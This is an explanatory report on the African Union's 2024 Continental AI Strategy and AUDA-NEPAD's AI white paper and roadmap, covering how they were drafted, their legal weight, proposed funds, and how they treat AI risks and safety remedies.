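# AUDA-NEPAD and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

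## The African Union bodies involved and how the strategy was made

AUDA-NEPAD is the development agency of the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states. Its name stands for the African Union Development Agency and the New Partnership for Africa's Development, the programme it grew out of. The agency, based in Midrand, South Africa, circulated a draft white paper on regulating and adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in early 2024 and released a roadmap on the same subject in February 2025. In July 2024, ministers of the AU's member states endorsed a different document, the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat in Addis Ababa, led the drafting of the strategy. All three texts present AI as a means of achieving Agenda 2063, the AU's fifty-year development plan. People often confuse them, partly because AUDA-NEPAD worked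 for more than a year on a text that it also called the continental AI strategy.

### Who decides, and who can bind member states

Governments make the AU's decisions through several bodies. The supreme organ is the Assembly of heads of state and government, which decides by consensus or by vote (Amani Africa, *Mapping the Roles of the African Union Commission*, 2023). The Executive Council, made up of ministers, answers to the Assembly. Below the Council are specialised technical committees, each made up of the ministers for one field. The committee on communication and ICT (information and communication technology) is responsible for AI. The Commission, the AU's secretariat and executive arm, carries out member states' decisions. Its staff may also draft texts that ministers then approve, as they did with the AI strategy.

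Under their rules of procedure, the Assembly and the Executive Council can issue regulations and directives that bind member states, as well as non-binding recommendations, declarations, resolutions and opinions. The Assembly can impose sanctions on a state that fails to comply with its decisions. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The ICT ministers' committee, the Commission and AUDA-NEPAD cannot by themselves bind a government to an AI policy.

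AUDA-NEPAD describes itself as the AU's technical implementation arm. It is accountable to the Assembly through a committee of heads of state and government, and is not a department of the Commission. In February 2026 the Assembly chose a successor to Egypt's president as chair of that committee and renewed the mandate of the agency's chief executive, Nardos Bekele-Thomas, for four years, according to African Business' *AU Assembly endorses AUDA‑NEPAD priorities, appoints new HSGOC chair* (2026).

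The African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), which wrote AUDA-NEPAD's AI documents, is tied to both the AU Commission and AUDA-NEPAD. The chairperson of the Commission appointed its ten experts in December 2016 (AUDA-NEPAD, 2016), and AUDA-NEPAD counts the panel among its own strategic initiatives. The panel advises the AU and its member states on new technologies. Its texts carry little official weight, as shown by a notice in the 2024 draft roadmap that the conclusions were the authors' own and not necessarily the view of the agency or of AU member states (AUDA-NEPAD, 2024).

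### The Commission's track: Sharm El Sheikh to Accra

The ICT ministers first took up AI in October 2019 at Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt. In the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019), they asked member states to establish a working group to study a common African stance on AI, a continent-wide capacity-building framework, and a think tank to assess and recommend joint projects. The ministers did not ask for a strategy, but the group discussed drafting an African AI strategy, as Egypt had proposed, at a session in Cairo on 3–4 December 2019, where it also compared the approaches of five countries, according to DataGuidance's *African Bodies* (2019).

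Egypt chaired the group, which held its first formal meeting online in February 2021. Egypt later hosted another meeting in Cairo. Intelligent CIO Africa's *Egypt hosts second meeting of African AI Working Group* reports that the main product of the 2019 and 2021 meetings was a common position paper on Africa's priority areas in AI. There is little public record of this work from then until November 2023, when the ICT ministers met in Addis Ababa and approved a conceptual framework that defined the key elements of a continental strategy.

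The Executive Council endorsed the framework on 14–15 February 2024. In the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees* (2024), the Council told the Commission to speed up work on a cybersecurity strategy and an AI strategy, each with an implementation roadmap. In a separate item, it asked the Commission for an African Digital Compact, a statement of African positions on digital policy for use in negotiating the Global Digital Compact. United Nations (UN) member states were due to adopt the latter, an agreement on digital cooperation, at the Summit of the Future that September. The Council also gave AUDA-NEPAD work on cybersecurity training and the AU's data policy, but none on AI.

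The Commission held online consultations, open to anyone, from 19 to 24 April 2024. The African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024), the notice for the consultations, listed four themes: opportunities, risks, capabilities and cooperation. Each theme had a half-hour panel, followed by an hour for public questions and comments. Written comments closed on 25 April, and by 9 May the Commission had a draft ready for validation. More than 130 ministers and experts met by video from 11 to 13 June, and the ministers unanimously endorsed both the AI strategy and the African Digital Compact. The Executive Council followed with its own endorsement at its session in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July.

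### AUDA-NEPAD's track, and its part in the final text

APET had meanwhile been working on its own strategy. It had recommended that Africa develop one, and experts met in Dakar, Senegal, in May 2022 to begin. Fawzi, a columnist for the Egyptian Gazette, reported that they left with a draft outline of five pillars and expected a launch in the first quarter of 2023. Instead, experts held a second writing workshop that quarter, in Kigali, Rwanda. According to AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023), they met to finalise the "AU-AI Continental Strategy", which member states were then to review and validate before heads of state launched it at their summit in early 2024. AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence Experts envision a transformative future for Africa* (2023) describes a third workshop, held in Addis Ababa in August 2023, that was also meant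 to finalise the text.

The launch did not happen. Instead, AUDA-NEPAD held an online dialogue on 29 February 2024, two weeks after the Executive Council had told the Commission to speed up work on its strategy, and presented the result of two years' work by more than 50 experts under a new name. AUDA-NEPAD's *Taking A Continental Leap Towards A Technologically Empowered Africa* (2024) describes it as an "AI Continental White Paper and Roadmap", open for comment, and gives no reason for the new title. The most likely explanation is that the Council's decision allowed for only one continental strategy and assigned it to the Commission.

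Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, an introduction to a set of journal articles on African AI policy, could not establish whether APET's drafting was part of the process begun at Sharm El Sheikh or separate from it. The credits in the finished strategy suggest two processes with some contact between them. In the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Commission names its infrastructure and energy commissioner, Amani Abou-Zeid, as leader of the work and three of her officials as its managers. AUDA-NEPAD had a seat on the task force that guided the drafting, alongside other AU institutions, the working group, UN agencies and the regional economic communities (blocs of neighbouring states, such as ECOWAS in West Africa). Three AUDA-NEPAD staff, Lukovi Seke, Kudakwashe Dandajena and Mercy Fomundam, appear in the long list of contributors.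 None of the six people who signed the February 2024 account for APET's secretariat is on it. The Commission mentions an earlier APET report on AI in its survey of African initiatives, but names the conceptual framework and the April consultations as the basis of the strategy.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, contributed more to the text than its place in the list suggests. In the May version, the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Commission thanked UNESCO for technical and financial support. In the July version, it thanked UNESCO only for technical support.

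### The strategy in outline

The strategy's vision is of an Africa that uses AI for its own development and what the Commission calls cultural renaissance, on terms that are "people-centric, development-oriented and inclusive". The executive summary lists five focus areas: harnessing the benefits of AI, addressing its risks, building capabilities, fostering regional and international cooperation, and stimulating investment. The body of the text has six headings, with a separate one for governance and regulation. Under these are fifteen action areas. One is the creation of governance systems and regulations at national and regional level. Four deal with the uptake of AI in the public sector, in priority fields such as agriculture, health and education, in private companies, and among start-ups. Another four cover datasets and computing power, skills, research, and media literacy. Two cover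 ethical principles and technical standards for safety and security. The remaining four are investment, cooperation within Africa, African participation in global AI governance, and partnerships with other parts of the world. The Commission also makes requests of itself, member states, companies and donors. The strategy's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030.

### What the endorsement means in law

The Executive Council approved the strategy in one line of a long decision that also covers the African Games and youth volunteering. The decision uses the word "endorses", while the Commission writes in the strategy that the Council "adopted" it. News reports use both words, and the choice makes no legal difference here. The strategy does not bind member states, because it is not a treaty and the Council did not issue it as a regulation or directive.

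Near the top of the decision, which the African Union (2024) published with the rest of the Accra texts, the Council stressed that it "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the Union". This is stock wording. The Council used nearly the same sentence in its February 2024 decision, and in the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialised Technical Committees* of February 2020 it attached a similar condition to a health accountability framework and a drug control plan. The condition applies to the Union, not its members. In practice, it means that endorsement brought the strategy no AU money and created no AU body. The strategy proposes a regional AI ethics board and an advisory board, each of which would need separate approval.

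Of member states the Council made four requests:

- to support the implementation of the strategy and of the African Digital Compact;
- to have their diplomats at the UN argue for the Compact's main recommendations in the Global Digital Compact talks;
- to take an active part in global negotiations on AI governance and promote the strategy there;
- to ensure access to energy, so that digital change reaches everyone.

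None has a deadline, a duty to report or a penalty. The Council also asked the Commission to hold an African conference on AI in 2025, to build on the strategy by developing others for sectors such as health and education, and to send both texts to the UN Secretary-General. It called on development banks, donors and companies to provide funding.

### Was it written for Africa or for the UN?

Two of those four requests are about diplomacy. Yilma and Wodajo use this to argue that the AU's overriding aim for the strategy was to have a statement of Africa's position to bring to the Global Digital Compact negotiations, rather than to govern AI in Africa. They therefore doubt that the strategy counts as a governance instrument at all.

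Yilma and Wodajo's best evidence is a speech in Accra by Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the Commission. In making the case for the two texts, he told ministers that they "will serve as advocacy instruments in favour of the African Common Position" in the final negotiations on the UN compact. Yilma and Wodajo find the same purpose in the forewords to the African Digital Compact. The timing also fits, since UN negotiators had a first draft of their compact in April 2024, the month of the Commission's consultations, and adopted the final version in September.

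Other AU statements, which they do not cite, also suggest this. The African Union's press release after the June meeting, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), describes both texts as Africa's contribution to the Global Digital Compact and the Summit of the Future. According to Arthur-Mensah's *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa* (2024), Abou-Zeid told reporters on the day the Accra session closed that the strategy had already gone to the UN to spell out Africa's position.

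They also argue that the strategy was rushed. Although the idea dated from 2019, they write, the text was largely the product of hurried and opaque work between April and July 2024, under pressure from the approaching UN summit and Europe's AI law. They think the quality suffered, and cite a passage in which the Commission offers the EU, Canadian and British AI laws as examples of good practice, although Canada had not enacted its bill and Britain had not formally introduced one. They also point to a March 2024 dialogue with the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The dialogue's organisers described it as a chance to inform the AU's strategy. They argue that a text produced this way could hardly express a distinctly African view of AI, and leaves governments to copy European rules.

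The charge of haste holds up, since only two weeks passed between the deadline for written comments and the draft for validation, and the public sessions allowed about four hours of open discussion in total for a continent of 55 states. The charge of opacity is harder to support, because anyone could attend those sessions or submit a form. Yilma and Wodajo also leave out the conceptual framework of November 2023, which meant the drafters already had something to build on in April.

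Describing the AI strategy as a negotiating brief for the UN talks overstates the connection between them. The Council's February 2024 decision explicitly tied the African Digital Compact to those talks, but it requested the AI strategy in a separate item that called for an implementation roadmap and did not mention the UN. In July the Council again treated the two documents separately, and its instruction to lobby in the UN compact negotiations covers only the African Digital Compact. One of that document's ten pillars is on AI. Under that pillar, the AU encourages member states to develop and harmonise AI policies and regulations that reflect the strategy's principles, which would be an odd use for a negotiating brief.

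In her foreword to the strategy, Abou-Zeid urges African countries to "accelerate the domestication of the strategy". Domestication is the AU's word for turning a continental text into national strategies, laws or institutions. Yilma and Wodajo quote this and reply that the Commission never makes clear what domestication involves. In some passages the Commission seems to want only national strategies, in others new laws and regulators, and it never lays out a path to legislation. That is a fair complaint about the drafting, but in the executive summary the African Union does call on member states to develop "regulatory instruments and frameworks" for the safety and security of advanced AI systems, which goes beyond writing another strategy. It also calls on the Commission for a five-year implementation plan. The timetable begins in 2025, after the UN had adopted its compact.

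## AUDA-NEPAD's white paper and roadmap

AUDA-NEPAD and APET, its expert panel, have put their names to five documents on AI, and the titles are easy to mix up:

- *AI for Africa*, an APET report from 2021;
- a white paper on regulating and adopting AI, with June 2023 on its imprint page, which AUDA-NEPAD made public as a draft on 29 February 2024;
- a draft roadmap for 2024–2033, from February 2024;
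- a white paper on AI and the future of work, from June 2024;
- the final roadmap, for 2025–2030, from February 2025.

Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, published the *AI for Africa Blueprint* with the South African government in 2021. It can be confused with APET's report of that year, which has almost the same title, and with AUDA-NEPAD's white paper, which people often call a "blueprint" for regulation. AUDA-NEPAD's own proposals for regulating AI are in the white paper and the two versions of the roadmap.

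### Who wrote the white paper, and what it claims to be

AUDA-NEPAD's white paper, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024), credits APET's ten members, a secretariat of eight and 21 outside researchers, most of them from African universities and start-ups. Two members of the secretariat worked for the AU Commission. The paper's credits list no funder. Throughout the paper, AUDA-NEPAD does not distinguish its own views from APET's.

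The white paper describes its own status inconsistently. AUDA-NEPAD calls it "this Continental Strategy" on the imprint page, but the introduction refers to a continental strategy that accompanies the white paper. In the chapter on regulation, APET recommends that an African AI council commission a continental strategy, as if none existed. AUDA-NEPAD still called its own document "this Continental Strategy" in the final roadmap, seven months after the Executive Council had endorsed the Commission's text. A year earlier, the agency had more cautiously subtitled the draft roadmap a contribution towards an AU strategy.

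### The European opening

AUDA-NEPAD took much of its white paper's opening from the European Commission's white paper on AI of February 2020. The borrowing is clearest in the statement of aims. The European Commission supported a "regulatory and investment oriented approach" that would promote the uptake of AI and address the risks of certain uses, and AUDA-NEPAD repeats this almost word for word. Its introduction also replaces Europe with Africa in sentences about public trust, attachment to the rule of law and the danger of fragmenting the single market.

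Some of the borrowed sentences make little sense in AUDA-NEPAD's white paper. AUDA-NEPAD invites readers to contribute to "the Commission's future decision-making", although the paper is not the AU Commission's. It also refers them to an accompanying Commission report on safety and liability law. This reference almost certainly comes from the European Commission's 2020 white paper, which was published with such a report.

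AUDA-NEPAD also made two substantive changes. The European Commission asked readers to respond to its options, whereas AUDA-NEPAD asks them to implement its recommendations, which is odd for a draft open for comment. AUDA-NEPAD also left out the sentence in which the European Commission excluded military AI from its paper's scope.

Yilma and Wodajo's concern about copying European rules applies less to the white paper, because AUDA-NEPAD copied European wording more than European rules. The European Commission went on to propose binding requirements for high-risk AI, but AUDA-NEPAD argued for voluntary rules wherever they might be enough.

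### Voluntary rules first

AUDA-NEPAD says governments should regulate only where they have identified a particular concern that markets and voluntary rules cannot deal with. It considers binding law probably unavoidable in three areas: copyright and patents on software; investment, technology transfer and accountability; and unfair competition. All of these except accountability are commercial matters.

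APET favours this approach partly because an industry code is quicker to amend than a statute. It also expects companies that police themselves to spend less on compliance and to leave regulators free for the serious cases. Its favourite example is Singapore's voluntary framework, under which a company assesses the risk of an AI system and then decides how closely people should supervise it. APET objects that two stricter models, the EU's AI Act and a 2022 US congressional bill on automated decisions, each cover only part of the field, since the EU act regulates high-risk systems and the US bill applies to large companies that make critical decisions. That is true, but a voluntary framework covers the whole field only in that any company may choose to follow it.

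The shortage of money and expertise among African regulators gives APET a better argument, since many of them could not inspect AI systems even if the law required it. But APET also describes foreign technology companies as dominant in Africa and accuses them of evading domestic laws, and companies that evade binding law are unlikely to be held back by a code of conduct. APET also writes of an "urgent need" for comprehensive frameworks to protect citizens, since in September 2022 no African country had a dedicated AI law and only Mauritius had a partial one, which covered licences for AI-based investment services.

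APET's first practical proposal is that every AU member state adopt a national AI strategy, because it thinks countries without one end up with foreign products that do not suit their priorities. It also wants each country to agree on ethical principles and then specify how to enforce them, borrowing from medicine's review committees, licences and professional boards. It cites work with Uganda's government that produced 9 foundational and 34 guiding principles.

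APET reports that just over half of African countries have privacy laws, and it wants the rest to adopt them. It adds that privacy law is not enough and that people also need legal protection against algorithmic discrimination. It reports that 14 countries had signed the AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data and eight had ratified it, but these figures date from June 2020, three years before it finished the paper.

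AUDA-NEPAD also calls for mechanisms to audit AI systems and explain their decisions. The chapter on data makes it a key requirement for organisations that users can find out why a system made a prediction, how confident it was and why it failed. A certification body would check a system against published standards, or verify the developer's own assessment, and then issue a certificate.

AUDA-NEPAD recommends regulatory sandboxes for products that existing law does not cover. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a plan agreed with the regulator, which may waive some of its usual rules. The African sandboxes AUDA-NEPAD describes are for financial products, so they offer limited guidance on products such as hospital diagnostic systems.

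National AI councils would oversee much of this, but the text describes two different kinds of council. In one passage, the councils are "industry-led" and supervise the ethical use of AI. In another, a council offers independent advice and draws its members from government, universities, companies and civil society. Under the first arrangement, companies would supervise themselves through both their own codes and the council.

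A proposed African Artificial Intelligence Research Institute would train specialists and work in several countries on legislation, human rights, fairness and privacy as well as technology. AUDA-NEPAD also wants the AU to require companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple to open offices or laboratories in each part of the continent. This is one of the few obligations it proposes, and it covers where companies are located rather than how their systems behave.

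Some of the advice would be hard to follow. APET urges governments to adopt "the African Union's Framework on Artificial Intelligence", from 2019, and to set up national bodies to oversee it. The AU's public record contains no such framework, and in 2019 its ministers had only asked for a working group. A passage on intellectual property switches to the first person singular ("I argue"), as though it came from one scholar's article. Errors like these suggest that nobody edited the draft closely before its release, and are a good reason to check its facts before relying on them.

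### Risks and remedies

In a short section of the white paper titled "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", AUDA-NEPAD names bias, loss of privacy and job losses as matters for government policy, and adds misuse as a matter for companies. The second of the section's three paragraphs is mostly about the investment, growth and better public services that responsible AI would bring, and the third largely repeats the first. Other chapters give more detail and cover some further risks.

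| Risk | Proposed remedy | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Policy and legal protection; tools to detect bias | Governments; African researchers |
| Loss of privacy | Data protection laws | Governments |
| Job losses | Retraining, job placement, unemployment benefits | Governments, with employers |
| Misuse | Ethical guidelines | Companies |
| Personal data leaking from trained models | Transparency and measures against leaks | African countries |
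| Harm from faulty systems | Rules on who is liable | African countries |
| Deepfakes and new chatbots such as ChatGPT | Guidance notes | AI councils |
| Surveillance and insecure work on gig platforms | Labour law | Governments |

The remedies for job losses and gig work are the most concrete, because they build on benefits, training schemes and labour laws that governments already know how to administer. On liability, APET mostly asks who is at fault when an algorithm causes harm and what the remedy should be. It leaves companies to write the guidelines on misuse, which would do little to stop a user who means harm. It is also inconsistent about bias, recommending tools against biased algorithms while listing the ability to make unbiased decisions among AI's benefits.

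APET discusses larger dangers in a chapter on myths. It calls the fear that machines will conquer or enslave people a misconception, on the grounds that even the most sophisticated algorithms cannot think as humans do. It says the same of the idea that AI could grow beyond control and wipe out humanity. This reasoning is weak, because a system does not have to think like a person to do serious damage, and in the same chapter APET describes an AI that could outperform humans at any task as a concept under development. As a result, the white paper's safety section offers governments no advice on testing or containing highly capable systems.

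### The proposed AU AI Fund

AUDA-NEPAD wants foreign governments and international organisations to pay for an African Union AI Fund of US$100 million over five years. Start-ups would get 70% of the money, and research would get the rest. Divided evenly among the 55 member states, the fund comes to about $360,000 per country per year.

APET expects grants of $500,000 to $1 million to support 100 to 200 start-ups and projects, which leaves no money to run the fund. The $70 million for start-ups would cover 70 to 140 grants of that size. APET hopes that 10 to 20 of these start-ups will become "unicorns", companies worth more than $1 billion, within five years. That would be 7% to 29% of them, and APET gives no basis for the target.

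The fund could still help young companies. By APET's figures, African AI start-ups raised only $11.63 million in 2020, and a single South African company raised about half of that. Another $14 million a year would have more than doubled the total. The fund would be too small to matter much to larger companies. InstaDeep, a Tunisian start-up, raised $100 million in January 2022, as much as the AU fund would spend in five years.

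A second fund, of $200 million, would lend to and buy shares in companies that had outgrown the grants, in amounts of $500,000 to $5 million. APET would place it in the African Investment Bank, which is still a proposal. The executive summary mentions only the $100 million fund and attributes some of the second fund's purposes to it, which is probably why the larger fund is less well known. APET suggests raising money from the World Bank, aid agencies, African governments, venture capital and companies' social responsibility budgets, but reports no pledges.

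Other incentives could cost far more than either fund. One is a subsidy of $1,000 a year for each farmer who adopts AI and precision agriculture. Subsidizing a million farmers would cost $1 billion a year, fifty times the grant fund's annual budget.

These plans rest on a forecast that AI could add $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, about half the economy's size when the forecast was made. The forecast assumes that Africa captures around 10% of the global AI market. That looks very optimistic, since APET also puts Africa's share of the world's research below 1%.

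### From white paper to roadmap

The roadmap gave AUDA-NEPAD a chance to turn this long list into a plan. The first draft covers ten years and has six pillars: human capital, infrastructure and data, an enabling environment, the economic climate, partnerships, and monitoring and evaluation. Its executive summary shares whole paragraphs with the white paper's, but the draft's wording is often firmer. For example, governments "should" offer tax cuts and fund university research in the draft roadmap, whereas they "could" do so in the white paper's summary.

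The final version covers six years, to 2030. AUDA-NEPAD kept all six pillars in the table of contents, but the executive summary lists five because it folds the economic climate into a pillar on partnerships and investment. The human capital pillar would add AI to the curriculum from primary school upwards, with special attention to women and young people. The infrastructure pillar covers high-performance computing, cross-border data-sharing agreements, and data centres that run on green energy. The plan for green data centres responds to the white paper, in which experts had called new data centres impractical without a reliable power supply.

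The third pillar keeps sandboxes, certification and self-regulation, and now lists them alongside "harmonized regulatory frameworks". This gives common rules across borders more prominence than they had in the white paper, which mostly left regulation to individual countries and their industries. It is less clear whether the plan for a single research institute remains, because AUDA-NEPAD's objectives for the final roadmap refer to AI research institutes across Africa.

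The summary combines the white paper's two funds into one, the AU AI Investment Fund. It has the same name as the white paper's $200 million fund but also covers research, which was part of the grant fund, and infrastructure, which neither fund covered. The summary gives no amount. If the fund has to pay for data centres and computing as well as start-ups, the white paper's $300 million is unlikely to be enough.

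Two of the roadmap's proposals deal with oversight. An AI Governance Advisory Council would give expert guidance on ethics, reducing risks and aligning regulations. It resembles the AU-level council in the white paper, though its name makes clear that its role is to advise. A continental dashboard would track progress in each member state. The white paper's recommendations on regulation include no equivalent.

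AUDA-NEPAD expects the dashboard to allow policy changes in real time and to ensure compliance with ethical frameworks. The second claim is overstated. A dashboard can show that a country has no AI regulator, if the country reports this, but neither the agency nor an advisory council can make the government appoint one.

The timetable is also general. By 2027, countries are to set up regulatory structures, run pilot projects and expand AI education. From 2028 to 2030, they are to extend AI across the main economic sectors and strengthen regulation. The executive summary gives no number of countries, budget or responsible ministry for any of these steps, so a government could report progress whether it had passed a law or only held a workshop.

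## How the Continental AI Strategy treats risk

The Commission set out the dangers of AI in two places in the strategy. An early chapter lists risks in four classes, and a later section deals with safety and security. Together they cover far more than the three-paragraph safety section in AUDA-NEPAD's white paper. The Commission is much less specific about who must do what to prevent the harms.

### Four classes of risk

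The African Union sorts the main risks as follows:

- Environmental risks: AI systems use a lot of energy, which adds to carbon emissions. Data centres need fresh water for cooling, often in places that are short of it, and discarded equipment becomes electronic waste.
- System-level risks: systems that learn from biased data can deepen discrimination, and those that process personal data can expose it. The Commission worries most about children, women and girls, whom online criminals already target.
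- Structural risks: AI may widen the gap between men and women, destroy jobs and leave people without access to technology further behind. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, may also infringe copyright.
- Risks to African values: these include disinformation and hate speech, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence that undermines national sovereignty, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

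The four classes describe where a harm comes from or what it damages, but not how likely or severe it is. Yet elsewhere in the strategy the Commission recommends "risk-based" regulation, which usually means stricter rules for more dangerous uses. A regulator could not tell from the classes whether a hospital's diagnostic system needs stricter rules than a shop's chatbot, since both can be biased and leak data.

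The Commission also proposes remedies for some risks but not others. For job losses, it proposes retraining, labour market studies and possible protections for gig workers. It mentions electronic waste only in its list of risks, and it omits environmental law from the existing laws that it says states should apply to AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) counts only 11 African countries with a law, policy or regulation on electronic waste, so most governments have no rules of their own to rely on.

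### Safety and security

The Commission considers an AI system safe and secure if intruders cannot get into it, no data leaks out, and its operators quickly find and contain any breach that does occur. Segun and colleagues use "AI safety" for preventing any unintended harm from a system and "AI security" for protecting it against malicious interference. By their usage, the Commission's definition covers only security. A chatbot that gives patients dangerous advice would meet that definition as long as nobody had hacked it.

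The Commission then describes a broader range of threats than its definition covers. It lists three groups, citing a British government paper on generative AI. The digital threats include cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation, child sexual abuse images and online violence against women. The political threat is that fake media will erode trust in government and democratic participation. The physical threats arise as companies and armed forces build generative AI into critical infrastructure and military systems.

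The Commission mentions autonomous weapons and the danger that military AI could lead to escalation. If a system wrongly predicts an attack, one side may raise its readiness, the other may respond in kind, and each response then seems to confirm the prediction. The Commission proposes research and a larger African role in international talks, but no limits on what African armies may buy or use.

The strategy mentions existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) once, in the part on global AI governance. There, the African Union Commission gives itself the job of leading Africa's participation in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The strategy does not describe these risks or suggest a position for African negotiators.

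The Continental AI Strategy also touches on loss of human control in its survey of earlier African initiatives, where it summarises Resolution 473, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the AU's human rights body, adopted in 2021. The resolution calls on states to maintain human control over AI and to make this a human rights principle. But the strategy does not include loss of control in its list of risks, and none of its proposed actions mentions human control. It also does not discuss the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Lesotho's communications minister, Nthati Moorosi, had spoken of that problem in June 2024, a month before the Executive Council endorsed the strategy.

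### What changed between May and July 2024

The May draft already included the four classes of risk, and most of the wording stayed the same. The more important changes concern surveillance, minorities and the bodies that would deal with risk.

In the draft, the African Union recommended effective regulation of AI-based surveillance, particularly where it hampers groups that defend people's rights. The final text replaces this with a recommendation on protecting children online. It still lists unlawful surveillance as a risk but includes no measure specifically to address it. AI-based surveillance is a current concern in several countries. Segun and colleagues report that police in Uganda credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists pointed to the government's human rights record.

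Some smaller edits between May and July have a similar effect. The drafters removed ethnic minorities from the list of groups at risk of discrimination, and removed racial stereotypes from the list of harms from generative AI. They also changed a warning that foreign AI may undermine "democratic sovereignty" to say "national sovereignty". The final text does not explain these edits. Most likely, some of the ministers and experts at the June meeting disliked wording that critics could use against their own governments.

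The draft included a regional AI observatory to do research and give governments technical advice and training. The final text gives nearly the same work to an advisory board. The draft's "African Alliance on AI", meant to act as a political bloc in global debates, including those on existential risk, became a coordination mechanism overseen by the Commission. The drafters also cut an annex that defined "strong AI" as a system able to perform the full range of human cognitive tasks and stated that no such system yet existed. The final text therefore does not define the kind of system that most debates about existential risk concern.

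The July version weakened the text in some places, but it also added a call for member states to regulate the safety and security of advanced AI systems.

### The remedies and their powers

The Commission's first remedy is existing law. It wants states to enact and enforce laws on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer rights, competition and related subjects, and to amend them where they don't cover harms from AI. These laws can bind both companies and public bodies and need no new institution. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Akana and King'ori expect data protection and governance laws to play a key role in regulating AI. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, but say enforcing data protection remains a problem.

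The Commission suggests new rules where existing law is inadequate, including on public purchasing of AI. It also wants independent national institutions to oversee the use of AI, enforce standards "as they emerge" and offer redress to people whose rights an AI system has violated. Each country's lawmakers would have to grant these institutions any real power over companies.

Impact assessments are meant to identify, before launch, how a system might affect people and to track its effects afterwards. The Commission presents UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment as good practice and suggests consulting affected communities, but it does not say who must carry out an assessment or that a bad result should stop a launch. It is firmer about schools, where it wants national and institutional checks on AI systems before teachers and pupils use them.

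The proposed regional AI Ethics Board would review applications from research groups seeking to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. The Commission does not say whether the board could forbid a project, as a university can forbid a medical trial after committee review. It also does not say whether groups would have to apply or what counts as large-scale. The board might have few applicants. According to Segun and colleagues, Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and the groups that build the largest systems work elsewhere.

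Public registers would list the AI systems in use in each member state, the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. A register would help journalists and patients find out that a system exists, which they often cannot do now. But the Commission does not say whether private companies would have to register their systems, or how soon anyone would have to report an incident.

The Commission also wants incentives for red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave to find its faults, and for contests that pay a bounty for each fault found. Outsiders can find serious problems this way, but they need access to the system and a developer willing to fix what they find. The Commission does not propose requiring developers to provide that access or fix the problems.

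The other three remedies are advisory and could not give orders to companies or governments. An expert group would assess AI's impact on peace and security. Segun and colleagues note that the AU has since appointed advisers for this task. A centre of excellence on AI safety and security would analyse risks to the digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. The Commission speaks of "designating" this centre, which suggests it would give the title to an existing institution. It does not ask the centre to test AI models. An annual conference would bring together governments, companies and international organisations to share experience and discuss solutions.

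### A worked example

Suppose a health ministry pays a foreign company for access to a general-purpose model and uses it to answer patients' questions. The company trained the model abroad and has no office in the country. The model then gives a patient incorrect dosing instructions for a drug.

| Remedy | Effect on the developer | Effect on the ministry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing laws | Only if they cover foreign suppliers | Direct, where the laws exist | Rules on who is liable for a wrong answer |
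| Purchasing standards | Indirect, through the contract | Direct | The content of the standards |
| Impact assessment | Only if it agrees to share information | Direct, if the state requires one | A duty to assess and to act on the result |
| AI Ethics Board | Probably none | None | A size threshold, a duty to apply, a power to refuse |
| Public register | Publicity at most | Direct, if the state sets one up | A duty and deadline for reporting incidents |
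| Red-teaming | Learns of faults | Learns of faults | Access to the model and a duty to fix it |
| National oversight body | Depends on national law | Direct | Standards and penalties |

The expert group, the centre and the conference would not deal with the case, although the centre might later study similar cases.

Most of the burden falls on the ministry, which knows least about how the model works. Its best tool is probably the contract, since it could refuse to buy until the company supplies test results in local languages and agrees to report faults. But a small country may not be a valuable enough customer to insist. To address this, Segun and colleagues usefully propose making the annual conference a permanent forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, that would negotiate with global technology companies on behalf of all AU members.

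A threshold for training compute would also help. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which gives its developer extra duties to test the model and report serious incidents. The African Union Commission could have proposed a similar rule for models that African governments buy, wherever the developer is based.

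### What the critics found

In an early critique from the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety, Chege asked in September 2024 whether the strategy offered concrete safety proposals or hype. Segun and colleagues, citing Chege, write that the strategy puts limited emphasis on technical safety measures, such as reliable detection of misinformation. That is broadly right, although the Commission does mention red-teaming and tools for auditing information systems. In *AI and Security in Africa*, a short review for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Enwereazu (2025) similarly complains that the Commission strongly endorses transparency but gives few details on how to achieve it.

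Segun and colleagues are friendlier critics who call the strategy a big step forward. Rachel Adams, the second author, is also listed as a contributor to the strategy. They examined the risks in Africa using the three categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk), then looked at what governments were doing. Their main evidence is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which recorded evidence of government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups. Only 11 of 41 African countries (26.8%) showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability, and only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds of activity.

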